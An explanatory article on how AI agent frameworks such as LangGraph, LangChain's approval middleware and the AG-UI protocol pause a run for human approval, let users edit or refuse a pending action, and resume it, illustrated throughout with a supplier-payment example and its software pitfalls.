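# Pausing, editing and resuming AI agents from the user interface

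## What does it mean to pause, edit and resume an agent's run?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task in steps, such as reading a mailbox, changing a file or sending a payment. After each step, it takes in the result and goes on to the next. Some steps are hard to undo, so developers often make the agent pause before such a step until a person approves it, refuses it, corrects it or answers a question. The agent then resumes from where it stopped.

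When an agent pauses to ask a question, the user answers it, but other people wrote the rule that triggered the question, designed the screen that shows it and programmed what happens afterwards. How much control the user has depends on all of these choices, most of which aren't visible on the screen.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces output. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the arguments it takes. The model can then produce a tool call, a structured request for an action with particular arguments, which ordinary software carries out. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this as a contract under which the model "never runs anything on its own". The application sends the model the user's message and the list of tools, and the model replies with one or more tool calls. The application runs them and sends a new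 request containing the original messages, the model's reply and the results. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call, normally with a final message.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works the same way. As Bolin explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), a single user message can set off hundreds of tool calls before the model replies and the user regains control. Codex also resends the conversation with every request, because it doesn't rely on a copy stored at the model's end. The surrounding software keeps the record of the work, which is very important for pausing.

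The natural place to pause an agent is between a tool call and its execution. At that point the action is only a name and some arguments (a pending action), and the software can run, change or drop it. This isn't always possible, because Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the application usually sees those calls only after the result is in. A developer who wants a person to approve an action is much better off putting it in a tool that the developer's own software executes.

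### The parties and the terms

For example, a user might ask the agent in a small company's accounting application to pay a supplier. The agent reads the $500 invoice and proposes a call to the `transfer_funds` tool, with the supplier as payee and $500 as the amount. But the user wants to pay $450, because the supplier has agreed to a discount that the invoice doesn't show.

The accounting application is the host, which shows the agent to the user and passes messages between them. The framework is the software library that runs the loop and saves the agent's state. The operator is the person or organisation that builds or deploys the agent and sets its rules, such as requiring approval for every transfer. In a program like Codex's command-line version, the host and framework are packaged together and run on the user's machine. In the accounting case, they may run on different machines, and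 different companies may have written them.

The accounting agent may hand part of the job to a remote agent, one run by somebody else, such as a payments company. A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, treats the remote agent as opaque. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), the caller sees only a description of the agent, an identifier for the task and the states the task passes through, not the agent's tools, memory, model or plan. A2A's definition of "user" covers automated services as well as people, so an approval that arrives over such a link did not necessarily come from a human.

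A run is one continuous stretch of the agent's work, which starts with an input and ends with completion, an error or a pause. A thread is a series of runs, with its own identifier, that share one conversation and one state. The state is whatever the agent needs to carry on, such as the messages so far, the figures from the invoice and any plan or draft. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a run's state from which the work can continue later. Terms vary between products (Bolin calls the stretch from a user's message to the agent's reply a "turn"), but the same distinctions apply across them.

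Strictly speaking, a paused run has ended. AG-UI's *Interrupts*, part of the documentation of a protocol between agents and user interfaces, says that the run ends with an interrupt, a pause that the agent's side starts in order to get something from outside. The answer arrives at the start of a new run on the same thread, so "resuming a run" means continuing its thread. LangChain's *Interrupts*, which documents the LangGraph framework, describes the thread's ID as a "persistent cursor". The framework loads the saved state when it receives the same ID, but a new ID makes the agent start with no saved state.

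### Four ways to intervene

A user might want to respond to the $500 transfer in different ways. LangChain's *Making it easier to build human-in-the-loop agents with interrupt* (2024) lists approving or rejecting an action, editing the agent's state and reviewing tool calls as separate patterns. A fourth is stopping an agent that hasn't asked for any input. These patterns are easy to confuse because each may appear on screen as a single button or text box.

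If the user can only approve or refuse the $500 transfer, then to pay the supplier $450 they have to refuse, explain the discount in a message and wait for the agent to propose a corrected transfer. This works only if the operator has built the agent to try again after a refusal.

Approving with edits is quicker. The user changes the amount to $450, and the framework executes the altered call. But the edit changes only that call, so the invoice in the agent's state and the model's original request still show $500. If the conversation doesn't record the change and the reason for it, the agent may later treat the missing $50 as an unpaid balance and propose to send it.

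Editing the state solves that problem but can leave a pending action out of date. Suppose the user corrects the invoice record to $450. Later steps that use the record will have the right figure, but the pending transfer was created before the correction, so its amount is still $500 unless the software discards the call and has the model propose a new one. A user who fixes the record and then presses "approve" could send the wrong amount.

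Sometimes the agent hasn't asked anything, but the user wants it to stop, perhaps because it has opened the wrong supplier's file. Tarbert (2025), in *Introducing AG-UI*, lists this as one of the difficulties of building interactive agents, since a user may stop one request midway while others continue, and both ends then need an orderly way to shut that request down. *Agent Loop*, the documentation of another framework, Strands Agents, describes a cancel call that ends the loop from outside. Because the agent isn't waiting for an answer, the signal has to reach it while it is working, and may arrive after it has sent a payment.

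An agent can also pause to ask for information, such as which bank account to pay from, even when no action is pending. It uses the user's reply in its next step, and the software needs the same ability to stop, wait and continue.

### Why the software has to save a paused run

The simplest way to make a program wait for a person is to halt it until they type a reply, as Python's built-in `input` function does. This is fine for a developer at a terminal, but LangChain points out that it blocks the whole process and doesn't really work outside a command line or a notebook. The accounting application would have to keep a process running on a server, with the agent's work in memory, until the user answered, which could take seconds or days. If the user closed the browser tab or the operator restarted the server to install an update in the meantime, anything held only in memory would be lost.

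In *Building LangGraph* (2025), an account of the framework's design, Campos argues that leaving an agent running while it waits for a reply scales "neither in time nor in volume". Keeping one agent running for a minute is no burden, but keeping thousands running for days is, and Campos allows for replies that take months.

The usual web request pattern is poorly suited to pausing an agent. In this pattern, which AG-UI contrasts with agents, a client makes a request, the server returns data and the interaction ends, so the server can't ask a question halfway through. Long connections are also fragile. Ghumare describes an A2A call that, by default, returns only when the remote agent has finished or needs something, and considers this sensible for a five-second answer but bad for a twenty-minute research job, where it is likely to cause timeouts. A person may take a whole weekend to reply,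 which is certainly too long to hold a connection open.

To pause an agent, the software has to save its work so that the process can stop. This is harder than saving a document, because the software also has to save the agent's place in the work. A developer can write an agent as one long loop in a single function, but its place then exists only in the running process, and Campos notes that nobody can save it in a portable form for another machine to pick up later. LangGraph avoids this problem by dividing the agent into discrete steps and saving checkpoints as it runs. It also stores the question the agent paused to ask, so the application can later find out that the thread is waiting and what it is waiting for. No process needs to stay alive, because the application can use the thread's ID to retrieve everything from storage. According to LangChain, an interrupted thread uses only storage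 space and can resume many months later on a different machine. LangChain is describing its own product, but the claim about resources follows from the design.

The same saved copies help with crashes. An agent that fails in the ninth minute of a ten-minute job can resume from a checkpoint and avoid repeating most of the work. Campos treats a pause for human input as an "expected interruption", which LangGraph handles with the same mechanism it already needed for unexpected ones.

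### The invoice from start to finish

With approval, editing and saving all in place, the payment could go like this:

1. The framework sends the model the user's request, the invoice and the list of tools. The model replies with a call to `transfer_funds` for $500.
2. The operator's rule requires approval for transfers, so the framework holds the call back. It saves a checkpoint and the question under the thread's ID, and the run ends with an interrupt.
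3. The host shows the user the payee, the amount and three choices: approve, edit or refuse. The user goes home without answering. No part of the agent is running.
4. The next morning the user opens the application again. The host looks up the thread, finds the question still open and displays it. The user changes $500 to $450 and approves.
5. The host sends that answer back with the thread's ID. The framework, possibly on a different server by now, loads the checkpoint and begins a new run.
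6. The framework calls the bank with the amount of $450. The bank confirms the payment, and the framework adds the confirmation to the conversation.
7. The model receives the updated conversation and writes a message telling the user that the supplier has received $450.

The user's one decision worked because other people had also made good decisions. Without the operator's rule, the agent would have sent $500 at the first step without asking. If the host's designer had provided only two buttons and no way to edit, the user could not have changed $500 to $450 in one answer. The result also depends on the framework's code using the edited amount at the sixth step, which the user can check only afterwards, by looking at the payment.

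### What LangGraph, AG-UI and A2A connect

Three systems cover different parts of that route. LangGraph is a framework that connects the model, the tools and the saved state inside one agent. LangChain's *LangGraph* (2024) announced it in January 2024 as a way to build agents whose steps can loop. The `interrupt` function, which now pauses a LangGraph agent, followed that December.

A2A connects AI agents, including those from different vendors. Google introduced it in April 2025 in *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025), which already mentioned tasks that take hours or days "when humans are in the loop". Google gave the protocol to the Linux Foundation that June (Google, *A year of open collaboration*, 2026). Version 1.0 followed in March 2026, and the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August.

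AG-UI connects an agent to the application in front of the user. CopilotKit, a company that makes interface components for agents, launched it in May 2025 after working with LangGraph and another framework, CrewAI. AG-UI's version 1.0 was still a draft when A2A had already frozen the wording of its own. AG-UI's *Agentic Protocols* presents the two protocols as complementary to each other and to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data. A single agent can use all three. In the invoice example, LangGraph could run the accounting agent and save its place overnight, while AG-UI carried the question to the screen and the answer back. A2A would be needed only if the accounting agent handed the payment to the payments company's agent and that agent needed to ask the question.

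## How does LangGraph pause a run and resume it?

A LangGraph agent is a graph of steps called nodes. Each node is a function that receives the agent's state and returns changes to it, and the edges between nodes determine which one runs next. In the accounting agent, one node might call the model and another might run the tool calls the model proposes, with an edge leading back to the first. To make the agent pause, the developer calls `interrupt()` inside a node.

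When LangGraph resumes a run, it executes the whole node again from the top, although from outside the agent appears to continue from the `interrupt()` call where it stopped. Most of the mistakes developers make with `interrupt()` come from this rerun, including some that would make the agent pay a supplier twice.

### From `interrupt()` to `Command(resume=...)`

The developer first gives the graph a checkpointer, the component that saves checkpoints. The simplest one keeps them in memory, which is fine for testing, but LangChain recommends one backed by a database for production. The caller, usually the host's server, supplies a thread ID with each request. A node that asks for approval can be very short:

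```python
def approval_node(state):
    approved = interrupt("Pay the supplier $500?")
    return {"approved": approved}
```

The pause and the restart then go like this:

1. The node calls `interrupt()` with a payload for the user. The payload has to be data that can be written as JSON, such as text, numbers and lists, so the details of a pending action are fine but a Python function isn't.
2. `interrupt()` finds no answer waiting, so it raises an exception, the mechanism that programs normally use to report errors. LangChain's *interrupt*, the reference page for the function, gives the exception's name as `GraphInterrupt`. It abandons the node at that line and passes up to LangGraph's runtime.
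3. The runtime catches the exception, the checkpointer saves the state under the thread ID, and the run ends.
4. The caller receives the payload, either in a field called `__interrupt__` or, if it uses LangGraph's event streaming, in `stream.interrupts`. According to LangChain's *Interrupt*, a remote client gets the payload with an ID and sometimes a description of the answer it should send.
5. When the user has answered, the host invokes the graph again with the same thread ID, passing `Command(resume=True)` where the input would normally go.
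6. The runtime loads the saved state and runs the node again. This time `interrupt()` has an answer, so it returns `True` and the node continues.

The answer can be true or false, a number such as 450, or a set of named fields. LangGraph delivers it without interpreting it, so `True` means "approved" only because the developer's code treats it that way.

### The node runs again from its first line

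LangGraph saves the agent's state between nodes, not inside them. When a node calls `interrupt()`, the exception that stops it discards whatever the node had computed since it began. On resuming, the runtime has the state from before the node and the answers given so far, so it has to run the node's function again from the start to get back to the question. LangChain's description of the graph as suspended "at the exact point" of the call is therefore accurate about where the node stops but not about where it resumes.

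Suppose a node inserts a record in an audit log and then asks three questions in sequence, about the payee, the amount and the bank account. The first run inserts a record and stops at the payee question. Each answer restarts the node from the top, so the insert runs four times and leaves four records for one payment. Code between the payee and amount questions runs three times, code between the amount and account questions twice, and code after the account question once.

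This is why LangChain tells developers to put side effects (changes to anything outside the program) after the interrupt or in a separate node. An effect that has to come earlier should be idempotent, meaning that repeating it changes nothing further. For instance, an "upsert" updates a database record if it exists and creates it otherwise, so running it four times still leaves a single record. When a node runs another graph, both that node and the interrupted node in the inner graph start again, so the same advice applies to the outer node's code.

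Calling the model before an interrupt in the same node is also risky. If the node calls the model to propose a payment and then interrupts for the user's approval, resuming calls the model a second time. The model may propose a different payment, and the approval would then apply to one the user never saw. The simple fix is to call the model in an earlier node, so the proposal is already in the saved state.

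Asking in a loop repeats more work than asking in sequence. Suppose a node looks up the company's balance, asks for an amount, and repeats both steps until the answer is a valid number, which the user gives on the third attempt. The node does one lookup before it first asks. After the first bad answer, it repeats that lookup and does another before asking again, which makes two. After the second bad answer, it does three. After the valid answer, it repeats those three before finishing, for a total of 1 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 9 lookups.

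For *n* questions the total is (1 + 2 + … + *n*) + *n*, or *n*(*n* + 3)/2. The total grows quadratically because the *n*th question adds *n* + 1 lookups, so doubling a large number of questions roughly quadruples it. LangChain used to call this "exponential re-execution" but has since removed the word "exponential". Exponential growth would multiply the total by a fixed factor with each extra question.

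The recommended alternative is to ask once each time the node runs. If the answer is invalid, the node stores a new question in the state and finishes normally, and an edge leads back to the same node. The lookup then runs twice per question, once before the node asks it and once when the answer arrives.

| Questions asked | Lookups with a loop inside the node | Lookups with an edge back to the node |
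| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 10 | 65 | 20 |
| 20 | 230 | 40 |

LangChain has recommended to JavaScript developers the kind of loop it warns Python developers against. The JavaScript example contains only the question and a check on the answer, so repeating it is harmless. But a developer who copied the loop and added a database insert to it would get nine records after three questions.

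### How LangGraph matches answers to questions

If a node calls `interrupt()` several times, LangGraph matches each saved answer to a call by position alone, ignoring the text of the question. In LangChain's published JavaScript source, a counter goes up by one at each call, and if the list of saved answers has an entry at the counter's position, the function returns it. Otherwise, the function adds the newly supplied answer to the list, or raises the exception if no new answer was supplied.

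This works as long as the node asks the same questions in the same order every time. Suppose the payment node checks a supplier database and, if the supplier is new, asks "Is this the right supplier?" before asking "Approve the $500 transfer?" The user says yes to the supplier question but leaves the transfer question open. In the meantime, a colleague marks the supplier as known. The user then refuses the transfer. The node restarts, skips the supplier question and reaches the transfer question, which is now first in order, so `interrupt()` returns the saved "yes". The agent sends the $500 despite the user's refusal. `interrupt()` does check that a new answer belongs at the end of the list, but here it returns the old answer before reaching that check.

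If a change in the database makes the node ask a question it previously skipped, that question can receive an answer meant for a later one. Deploying a new version of the node while runs are waiting can cause the same mismatch. To be safe, a node should choose its questions based on its saved state, or ask only one.

An error handler that catches every exception can prevent the pause. Developers often wrap a risky operation in `try` and `except` so that a failure at the bank doesn't crash the agent. But `interrupt()` pauses by raising an exception, and if the handler catches it, the run doesn't pause and the user never sees the question. If the handler returns an error message, the model will probably respond as if the transfer had failed. If the handler only logs the problem and the transfer comes after it, the money is sent without approval. LangChain recommends catching only specific errors,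 such as a network failure, or keeping the `interrupt()` call outside the `try` block.

When two nodes run in parallel and both pause, either question could come first, so position isn't enough to match answers to questions. LangGraph gives each interrupt an ID, and the host sends back answers labelled with those IDs. This way, the answer about one supplier can't be applied to the question about the other. In the JavaScript source, LangGraph computes the ID from the paused task's location in the graph, so two successive questions from the same node share an ID. If a user double-clicks "approve" and the host sends the answer twice, the ID alone won't stop the second copy from answering the node's next question.

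### Approval inside the tool or in a separate node

There are two obvious places to ask about the invoice. The developer can put the question in the payment tool itself:

```python
@tool
def transfer_funds(payee: str, amount: float):
    answer = interrupt({"payee": payee, "amount": amount})
    if answer["action"] == "approve":
        return bank.transfer(payee, answer.get("amount", amount))
    return "The user refused this transfer."
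```

To pay $450, the host resumes the run with `Command(resume={"action": "approve", "amount": 450})`, and the tool uses the new amount instead of the model's. The advantage of putting the question inside the tool is that every call to `transfer_funds` triggers it, wherever in the graph the call comes from.

The disadvantage is that resuming restarts the whole node that runs the tool. In LangChain's example of this design, one node goes through all the tool calls in the model's reply, one after another. Suppose the model proposes payments to two suppliers in the same reply. The user approves the payment to supplier A, the tool sends it, and the node pauses to ask about supplier B. When the user approves B, the node starts again from the top, reuses the saved approval for A, and pays A a second time before paying B.

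The other option is to give the question its own node and make the payment in the next one:

```python
def approval_node(state):
    answer = interrupt({"payee": state["payee"], "amount": state["amount"]})
    if answer["action"] == "approve":
        amount = answer.get("amount", state["amount"])
        return Command(update={"amount": amount}, goto="pay")
    return Command(goto="cancel")
```

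Now resuming repeats only the question. The corrected amount goes into the state before the `pay` node starts, so later steps see $450 as well. But if a developer later adds another edge to `pay`, or lets another node call the bank, those payments go out without anyone being asked. If the question is inside the tool instead, nobody can call the tool without being asked. To limit what LangGraph repeats as well, a developer can keep the question in the tool and run each tool call as its own task.

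Neither design guarantees that the bank receives exactly one payment. If the server fails after the bank has accepted the transfer but before LangGraph has saved the result, a retry sends the money again. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested LangGraph 1.2.9 on scripted workflows without a language model and counted how often each action ran. Recorded work ran exactly once across interrupts, but LangGraph repeated it after Khan killed the process. When several processes resumed the same interrupt at once, each usually carried out the approved action, and two processes on separate machines duplicated it in all ten trials.

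The best protection is for the tool to attach a unique reference to the payment, so that the bank recognises a repeat and ignores it. LangChain also advises rechecking outside information after a long pause, since somebody may have paid the invoice by hand overnight. The agent should also confirm that the user still has permission to approve payments, if that could have changed.

When a company approves payments in a separate system, LangChain suggests treating the resume value only as a sign that the person has come back, and looking up the decision in the approval system. If it's still pending, the agent should pause again without resubmitting the payment.

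### Checking the form of an answer

By default, `interrupt()` accepts whatever the host sends. Since version 1.2.12, a developer can pass it a `response_schema` that describes the answer the node expects. For the invoice, the schema might require a true-or-false field called `approved` and a number called `amount`. The host receives the schema along with the question and can use it to build a form. LangSmith Studio, LangChain's tool for inspecting agents, displays such a schema as a toggle and labelled boxes instead of raw JSON.

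LangGraph enforces the schema if the developer wrote it as a Python type (a Pydantic model, a `TypedDict` or a dataclass). It converts the type to JSON Schema for the host and validates the answer on resume. An amount of "four fifty" then causes an error, and the host can send a corrected answer on the same thread. If the developer supplies a ready-made JSON Schema, LangGraph passes it to the host unchanged but doesn't check the answer against it. The two look the same to the user, but with the ready-made schema, a host that is faulty or skips validation can send "four fifty" to the payment code.

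Even an enforced schema checks only the form. An amount of 4,500, typed by someone who meant 450, is a perfectly valid number.

### Static breakpoints

LangGraph can also pause a run without `interrupt()`. The settings `interrupt_before` and `interrupt_after` each take a list of node names and stop the graph before or after each of those nodes. With `interrupt_before=["pay"]`, the accounting agent stops whenever it is about to enter the `pay` node. This method also needs a checkpointer, and the caller resumes the run by invoking the graph with `None` as the input.

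A breakpoint avoids the replay problem, because a node that hasn't started has nothing to repeat. But it is much cruder, because it can't depend on the size of the payment, it includes no question for the user, and resuming with `None` doesn't provide an answer. To refuse the payment, the user has to leave the run paused forever, or the host has to change the saved state before continuing. LangChain recommends breakpoints for debugging, when a developer wants to step through the graph one node at a time, and `interrupt()` for getting decisions from people.

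The two also differ in who can set them. A developer writes `interrupt()` calls into the agent's code. Breakpoints can come from the developer, who sets them when building the graph, or from the caller, who sets them for an individual request. A host could therefore pause one user's payments and not another's without changing the agent. It could also omit the breakpoint from the next request, so the operator can't rely on a breakpoint set this way unless the operator also controls the host.

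### LangChain's ready-made approval step

Many developers don't need to write any of this themselves. LangChain supplies a component for approving tool calls, which LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes. It is a piece of middleware, meaning code that runs around the agent's calls to the model and its tools, and it uses `interrupt()` underneath. The developer lists the tools that need review and the decisions that a person may make about each:

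```python
HumanInTheLoopMiddleware(
    interrupt_on={
        "transfer_funds": {"allowed_decisions": ["approve", "edit", "reject"]},
        "read_invoice": False,
    }
)
```

There are now four possible decisions, since LangChain has added "respond" to the usual approve, edit and reject:

| Decision | What happens to the $500 transfer | What the model receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve | It runs as proposed | The tool's result |
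| Edit | It runs with the user's changes, such as $450 | The result, after a note that a person replaced the call |
| Reject | It doesn't run | An error with the user's reason, or a default message against retrying |
| Respond | It doesn't run | The user's text, as a successful result |

The note after an edit is meant to keep the agent from later sending the "missing" $50. It lists the arguments that actually ran and includes the instruction "Do not re-issue your original call." It doesn't include the user's reason for the change, so the model still has no information about the discount. The developer can reword the note or turn it off. LangChain still advises reviewers to keep their edits small, because a large change may lead the model to reconsider its approach and run the tool again.

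"Respond" is for tools that exist only to ask the user something, such as which account to use. It is the wrong choice for refusing an action. If a user typed "No, we agreed a discount" into a box that sent a "respond" decision, the middleware would skip the transfer but present the text to the model as the result of a successful one. The agent might then report that the supplier had been paid. Leaving "respond" out of the allowed decisions for `transfer_funds`, as above, prevents this.

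According to LangChain's *HumanInTheLoopMiddleware*, a tool missing from the list of tools runs without review. If an operator adds a `refund_customer` tool and forgets to list it, the agent will issue refunds without asking anyone.

By default, the middleware pauses once for each model reply, before running any of the tools the reply calls, and lists every call that needs a decision. The host has to return the decisions in the same order. If it sorted the payments by size for display and returned the decisions in that order, the user's approvals could go to the wrong payments. A newer "per-call" mode, available from version 1.4.6 of the `langchain` library, raises a separate interrupt for each call and matches decisions to calls by ID. In this mode, tools that don't need review run straight away, and LangGraph checks each decision before saving it. An edit can change a call's arguments but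 can't switch to a different tool, although the default mode allows that switch. LangChain recommends per-call mode for new agents and plans to make it the default.

In per-call mode, if the host sends several answers together and one is invalid, the tools for the valid ones may run even though their interrupts still show as pending. If those tools make payments, a user who approves them again will pay twice. The host can avoid this by checking every answer against the schema before sending them, or by sending them one at a time.

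Operators can also attach a test, called `when`, so that the middleware asks the user only about certain calls, such as transfers above a limit. The middleware runs this test again on resuming, which can cause another replay problem. Suppose the test reads the limit from the company's settings. The limit is $400 when the agent proposes a $500 transfer, so the middleware asks the user. Before the user answers, an administrator raises the limit to $1,000. The user rejects the transfer, but it is now under the limit, so the middleware ignores the rejection and runs the tool. LangChain warns that the test has to give the same result for the same call every time, as it would with a limit fixed in the code.

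## How does AG-UI carry the agent's question to the user and the answer back?

When a LangGraph node calls `interrupt()`, the question goes back to the program that started the run. If one team wrote both the agent and the screen, it can use any format. But the accounting application might show a LangGraph agent's questions this year and a Strands agent's next year, and its developers don't want to write new code for each framework. AG-UI gives them one format for questions and answers, along with rules for when the host may continue. It doesn't define what effect an answer has, which matters most when the user refuses.

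### Why the run ends instead of waiting

A host starts a run by sending the agent a `RunAgentInput`, which contains the thread's ID, the conversation so far, the shared state and a list of any tools the host offers. The agent responds with a stream of events carrying text, tool calls and changes to the state. According to AG-UI's *Run Input*, the host sends exactly one message per exchange. It cannot send anything to a run in progress, and AG-UI's *Event Patterns* prohibits agents from requiring it to. An agent that needs an answer therefore ends its run, and the host puts the answer in the `RunAgentInput` that starts the next run.

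This way, neither side has to keep a connection open while the user thinks. But a user who sees the agent open the wrong supplier's file can't send it a correction during the run. They have to stop the run or let it end.

Every run that doesn't fail ends with a `RUN_FINISHED` event, whose `outcome` field records how the run ended. A missing outcome counts as success. If the agent stopped to ask something, the outcome has type `interrupt` and lists one or more questions. AG-UI's *Interrupts and Resume*, a September 2026 draft of the rules for version 1.0, forbids agents from reporting such a run as a success.

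### The question and the answer as messages

Each question in the list is an object called an `Interrupt`. These are its main fields:

| Field | Contents | In the invoice example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `id` | An identifier, which the answer repeats | `int-1` |
| `reason` | The kind of question, which helps the host choose a display | `tool_call` |
| `message` | Text for the person who answers | "Pay Acme Ltd $500?" |
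| `toolCallId` | The pending action that the question concerns | `call-1` |
| `responseSchema` | A description of the answer the agent expects | An approval, with optional edits |
| `expiresAt` | The deadline for answering | 5 p.m. on Friday |

AG-UI's July 2026 documentation requires only the `id` and `reason` fields. It defines three standard reasons: `tool_call` for a pending action, `input_required` for missing information and `confirmation` for a yes-or-no question that isn't tied to a tool. Frameworks can add their own, such as `langgraph:database_modification`. A host that doesn't recognise the reason must still show the question using the message and the schema, so a host without a payments screen can still display a sentence and a form.

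AG-UI doesn't check that the message matches the action. If the agent's developer lets the model write the message, it could read "Pay Acme Ltd $50?" while the tool call contains $500. To let the user catch a mismatch, the host can show the tool call's actual arguments beside the message. It has already received them in the tool-call events and can find the right ones using `toolCallId`.

The agent's question about the invoice looks like this:

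```json
{
  "type": "RUN_FINISHED",
  "threadId": "invoices-7",
  "runId": "run-1",
  "outcome": {
    "type": "interrupt",
    "interrupts": [{
      "id": "int-1",
      "reason": "tool_call",
      "message": "Pay Acme Ltd $500?",
      "toolCallId": "call-1",
      "responseSchema": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "approved": { "type": "boolean" },
          "editedArgs": { "type": "object" }
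        },
        "required": ["approved"]
      },
      "expiresAt": "2026-12-11T17:00:00Z"
    }]
  }
}
```

The next morning the user changes the amount and approves. The host sends a new `RunAgentInput`, shown here without the conversation and state that travel with it:

```json
{
  "threadId": "invoices-7",
  "runId": "run-2",
  "resume": [{
    "interruptId": "int-1",
    "status": "resolved",
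    "payload": {
      "approved": true,
      "editedArgs": { "payee": "Acme Ltd", "amount": 450 }
    }
  }]
}
```

Each entry in the `resume` list answers one question. Its status is `resolved` if the user responded and `cancelled` if they closed the question without responding. Its payload contains the response, so a cancelled entry normally has none. AG-UI has since added an optional `metadata` field for information about the answer, such as a signature to show that nobody tampered with it.

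### Approving with edits

The payee appears in `editedArgs` even though the user changed only the amount, because the agent's side replaces all the original arguments with `editedArgs` rather than merging the two. If the host sent only `{"amount": 450}`, the tool would receive no payee. Replacement is slightly more work for the host, but the payload contains exactly what the user approved, and the user can remove an optional argument by leaving it out.

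The operator decides whether the user may edit. If the schema includes `editedArgs`, the host may offer an edit form. Otherwise, the user can only approve or refuse. AG-UI recommends this pattern but doesn't require it, and a payload can be any JSON value, so the field names have to match the agent's code. The `transfer_funds` tool in the LangGraph example reads `action` and `amount`, so it would crash on the payload above. Worse, a tool that read only `approved` would send the original $500 even though the user had changed the amount on the screen.

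The schema gives little protection against this kind of mistake because checking the payload against it is optional. Under the July documentation, an agent may do this check and a host should, but neither is required to.

### The audit trail

Three records together show what happened to the payment:

1. The `ToolCallArgs` events from the first run contain the agent's proposal to pay $500.
2. The `resume` payload that starts the second run contains the user's approval and the new amount of $450.
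3. The `ToolCallResult` event from the second run contains the outcome.

In the second run, the agent sends only a result, labelled with the original `toolCallId`, and doesn't repeat the tool call. A host that builds its payment history from calls and results alone would therefore show a request for $500 beside a result for $450, without explaining the difference.

The user's decision is also the easiest of these records to lose, because it is the only one that travels from the host to the agent. A logging service that stores only the agent's events would miss it. AG-UI's *Runs and Steps* allows, but doesn't require, the agent to solve this by copying the input into the event that opens the second run.

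The result is only as useful as the tool's output. If `transfer_funds` returns "done", the trail proves that the user asked for $450 but not that the bank sent that amount. It would be better for the tool to return the bank's confirmation, including the amount.

### Why a refusal is only data

If the user refuses the transfer, the host sends `{"approved": false}` as the payload. The status is still `resolved` because the user answered. AG-UI does not block the payment itself. The agent's side reads the payload and decides what to do.

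There's a reasonable case for this design, because a protocol-wide "refused" status wouldn't suit the many questions that don't have a yes-or-no answer, such as which bank account to use or what the company's revenue was last quarter. But without that status, the host can't guarantee that its "refuse" button works.

It's easy to write code that treats a refusal as approval. The short LangGraph node shown earlier stores whatever `interrupt()` returns as `approved`, so if the host answers with a plain `False`, a later test of `if state["approved"]` stops the payment. But if the host follows AG-UI's pattern and the integration passes the payload on unchanged, the stored value is `{"approved": False}`. Python treats any non-empty dictionary as true, so the same test would let the payment through.

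A host may also send an answer using names the agent doesn't expect. The examples in CopilotKit's *useInterrupt* send `approved` from one button and `accepted` from another, and a "Cancel" button in CopilotKit's *Headless Interrupts* sends `{"cancelled": true}` as an ordinary answer. Each works with an agent written to expect it, but if a developer copies a button without checking the agent's code, the agent may ignore the answer.

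AG-UI's September draft also lets the agent's side decide how a cancelled question affects the agent's work. In one of AG-UI's examples, the user approves two emails and cancels a third, and the agent treats the third as not executed. A payment agent should treat a cancellation as a refusal.

### The rules for answering

A host has to answer or cancel every open question at once. Suppose the agent asks about payments to suppliers A and B, and the user approves A but wants to check B's invoice tomorrow. The host can hold the approval of A until the user has decided about B, or it can cancel the question about B and let A's payment go ahead. It can't send only the answer about A, because the agent would have to guess whether the user had refused B or just hadn't got to it ("Omission is not abandonment", in the words of AG-UI's draft). One difficult decision can therefore delay the easy ones.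 LangGraph's per-call mode avoids this by accepting answers one at a time, so a host that connects to it through AG-UI gives up some flexibility.

Open questions also block new input. If the user ignores the payment question and types "What's our bank balance?", the host has to send an answer or a cancellation for the payment along with that message. Otherwise the agent could continue without the approval it asked for. Many models also reject a conversation in which a tool call has no result, a reason AG-UI's *Tool Calls* gives for a related case. A host could treat the new message as a cancellation, but it should tell the user that it has done so.

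AG-UI's July documentation requires that sending the same answer twice be safe. If the connection drops just after the user clicks "approve", the host can't detect whether the answer arrived, so it needs to be able to send it again without paying the supplier twice. The rule applies only when the thread, question, status and payload are all the same, so it doesn't cover a user who approves $450, sees no response and then approves $400. AG-UI can't enforce the rule, so the tool still needs to attach a unique reference to each payment.

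Before the event that ends the run, the agent has to send the host a copy of any messages and state it will need to continue. LangGraph resumes by loading a checkpoint, while another framework may rebuild its place from the messages and state that the host sends back. AG-UI requires both methods to look the same to the host, so it treats a framework's checkpoints as an optimisation that the protocol doesn't depend on.

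TanStack, an open-source project that makes libraries for web applications, supports the second approach. Its server can run without storing anything by rebuilding the list of open questions from the history that the host submits. TanStack warns that this mode has no protection against replayed answers and can't guarantee that an action runs exactly once. Because the server relies on the host's record of what was asked, this mode seems a poor choice for approving payments unless the operator also controls the host.

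Finally, a question can have a deadline. For example, the supplier's discount might end on Friday, after which $450 would be the wrong amount. In the July documentation, a host must not send an answer after `expiresAt`, and a late one causes an error. Taken literally, this could leave a thread stuck forever, because the host can't continue without addressing the expired question, but any answer or cancellation would be late. The September draft fixes this by requiring the host to cancel an expired question before the thread can continue.

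The draft also does not specify the deadline's format and lets the host judge whether the deadline has passed. An operator who needs a firm deadline should therefore have the payment tool check the time itself.

### Asking through a tool in the interface

An agent can also ask the user something without raising an interrupt, by calling what AG-UI calls a frontend tool. The `RunAgentInput` lists these tools, and the host runs them. They might draw a chart or open a page. AG-UI's example tool `confirmAction` asks the user to confirm an action. It takes a description of the action, an importance level from "low" to "critical" and any further details.

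For the invoice, it would work like this:

1. The model calls `confirmAction` with the description "Pay Acme Ltd $500".
2. The agent's side leaves the call without a result and ends the run as a success. It can name the unanswered call in a field called `pendingToolCallIds`.
3. The host shows the question, and the user declines because of the discount.
4. The host starts a new run. The conversation in its `RunAgentInput` now includes a tool result stating that the user declined and why.
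5. The model reads the result and decides what to do next.

According to AG-UI, the second step counts as a success because the agent can't determine whether it is waiting for anything. A call to a tool that draws a chart may finish the job, and only the host's rules determine whether its result starts another run. The agent therefore reports only that the run is complete and that some tool calls have no result. If the thread continues, the host has to supply a result for every one of those calls, even if that result is a refusal or an error message.

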